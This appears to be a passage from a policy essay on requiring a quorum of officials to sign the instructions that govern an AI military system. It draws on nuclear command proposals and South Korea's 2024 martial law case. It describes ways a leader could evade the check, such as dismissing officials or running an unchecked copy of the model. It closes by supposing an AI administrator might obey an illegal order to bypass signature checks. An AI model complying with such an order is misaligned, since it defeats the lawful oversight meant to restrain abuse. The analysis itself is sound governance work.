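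Exact rules fit the comparison with wallets much better. The officials could approve a map of where the drones may fly, a list of permitted weapons and a maximum number of strikes per hour. An ordinary program outside the model could enforce all three without interpreting any prose. If the program blocked every strike inside the country's own borders, the presidential representative in the example could not use the new sentence to direct a strike at a domestic crowd, however the model interpreted it.

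Some of the most important distinctions can't be written as a list. A program can check coordinates, but it can't easily tell a soldier from a civilian carrying a rifle. Signatures therefore give strong control over the limits of what the system can do, but weaker control over its judgment within those limits.

### Commands that cannot wait

PTI needs the root key about four times a year and can announce each ceremony months ahead. Changes to standing instructions could follow a similar schedule, perhaps with one meeting a month, but individual strike orders could not.

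Suppose commanders issue 40 strike orders a day and an official needs ten minutes to check each one properly. Four approvals per order would take 1,600 minutes a day, or nearly four hours for each of the seven officials. They would soon either approve orders without reading them or hand the work to deputies. The example avoids this by requiring a quorum to change the instructions and letting a commander decide on individual strikes.

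Nuclear command shows how the need for speed can shape a system of authorization. The former launch officer Bruce Blair wrote that the American system was designed "to speedily enable, not block" the use of nuclear weapons (Blair 2020, in *Loose Cannons*). After the president gives an order, the military's command center sends launch orders and unlock codes directly to the crews.

Betts and Waxman would require two certifications when the United States uses nuclear weapons first, but not when an enemy is attacking and speed matters most. The same division could work for AI, with several approvals for starting an operation and none for intercepting an incoming missile. However, someone must decide whether an attack is under way, and if the president decides alone, a false or mistaken claim of attack would remove the check.

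Another way to save time is to approve decisions in advance. NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* proposes that any pre-planned nuclear option first pass a full policy and legal review across the government. In the example, the seven officials could prepare wartime instructions during peacetime, and one commander could activate them within seconds. Drift's council shows the danger of letting approvals sit unused for too long. The officials should state the conditions for activation and let the approval expire after, say, 90 days.

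The Modern War Institute proposes a different default for serious actions, in which the system waits for a fixed time and aborts if authorization does not arrive. This suits a planned strike, which can usually happen later, but works badly for missile defence, because doing nothing lets the missile through.

Secrecy is a separate difficulty. PTI broadcasts its ceremonies, and viewers can check the staff's actions against a published script. The officials in the example would meet in secret, so the public could not check whether four of them had read the text or even attended. The nearest substitute is a record for a few cleared legislators, and its value depends on whether they can act on what they learn.

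### Would a determined president treat the quorum as a formality?

Bybit's signers and Sky Mavis wanted to keep thieves out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists, among the people who might take control of an automated military, foreign enemies, employees of the companies that build it, and leaders already in power. A quorum of officials helps protect against the enemies and employees much as it helps protect a wallet from thieves. Leaders in power are different because they choose the officials.

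In the example, the president can appoint and dismiss every official except the legislature's. If three officials are already willing to approve the new sentence, the president has to replace only one of the others, and the successor will know that the previous official was dismissed for refusing. The president could also order the ministry to run a copy of the model on machines that don't check signatures.

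South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol faced a similar requirement when he declared martial law on 3 December 2024. Under Korean law, the Cabinet must deliberate on such a declaration, and the prime minister and the ministers concerned must countersign the president's written act, according to I-CONnect, the blog of the *International Journal of Constitutional Law*. The deliberation reportedly lasted five minutes, and there was no official record of it.

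The Constitutional Court found that Yoon briefly explained his purpose to the prime minister and nine ministers without letting them give their opinions, according to The Korea Times (2025). In November 2026, a majority of the Supreme Court concluded that the meeting could not have constrained him. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case* reports that he acted as soon as he had a quorum and that the meeting was little more than a formality.

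This is strong evidence that a leader can satisfy a headcount without submitting to anyone's judgment. The Korean rule was weaker than the one in the example, though, because the ministers had a right to deliberate but no vote that could stop the declaration. American proposals on nuclear weapons differ in a similar way, according to the Arms Control Association. Some would require the vice president and the speaker of the House to agree with the president, while others would require the president only to consult advisers, whose advice would not be binding. Yoon's meeting shows the risk of requiring only consultation, but it provides less evidence about a rule under which four refusals block the act.

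The countersignature requirement was closer to such a rule, but nothing enforced it. Prosecutors accused the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, of trying to collect ministers' signatures after the declaration, and of drafting a proclamation and later disposing of it. Soldiers had gone to the parliament building without waiting for the paperwork. A machine that checks signatures would not have loaded unsigned instructions, so the missing approvals would have been an obstacle that night.

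The meeting did not stop Yoon, but it provided witnesses and evidence that later helped hold him to account. Han and several ministers testified that he had decided alone, and the Constitutional Court relied on the lack of proper deliberation when it removed him from office in April 2025. A criminal court also sentenced him to prison, partly for violating ministers' right to deliberate, according to KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. Without the requirement to deliberate, there would have been fewer witnesses, and ministers would not have had that right.

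The prospect of a trial might also make officials hesitate to approve. They can draw mixed lessons from Han's case. A trial court sentenced him to 23 years and an appeals court reduced this to 15, but the Supreme Court held that his proposal to assemble a quorum did not prove that he meant to help Yoon. It sent the case back and found that some of his later conduct could still count against him. Officials need to know that they can attend a meeting to object without a court treating their attendance as complicity.

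**Delay.** It is harder to tell how much the requirement slowed Yoon. A special counsel alleged that he first called six Cabinet members and summoned more to reach a quorum only when Han suggested it. The courts acquitted Yoon of lying about this because the evidence was insufficient, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026). The Supreme Court's finding that he acted once he had a quorum suggests that he waited for one, but probably not for long.

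The delay in the example could be longer. A new official's key might become valid only 30 days after appointment, and a change might take effect only seven days after approval. A president who replaced an opponent to get the fourth signature would then have to wait 37 days, during which the legislature's official could warn the committee. That official would need a legal right to disclose secret proposals to the committee.

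These waiting periods would also delay an elected president who had a good reason for the change. Whitlark (2019) urges caution before Congress legislates oversight of the president's nuclear authority. Betts and Waxman expect strong constitutional objections to their plan, but reply that a second and third official would help ensure that the military carries out only genuine presidential orders. A quorum for standing instructions would interfere less than their plan, since the president could still command the forces under the existing instructions.

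Accountability after the fact worked in South Korea because parliament and the courts survived. It might not work against a president whose AI system could keep judges and legislators from meeting. The quorum would then be useful mainly for the warning it gave before the new instructions took effect, while soldiers and officials could still refuse to help.

A clear law could make refusal easier. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military leaders to check any emergency order from President Nixon with him or the secretary of state, although he had no legal authority to intervene. Betts and Waxman argue that a formal requirement would put such resistance "on firm legal footing". In the example, if the president told an administrator to bypass the signature check, the administrator would know the order was illegal and could refuse it. The law would also have to require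 a human administrator, because an AI might comply.
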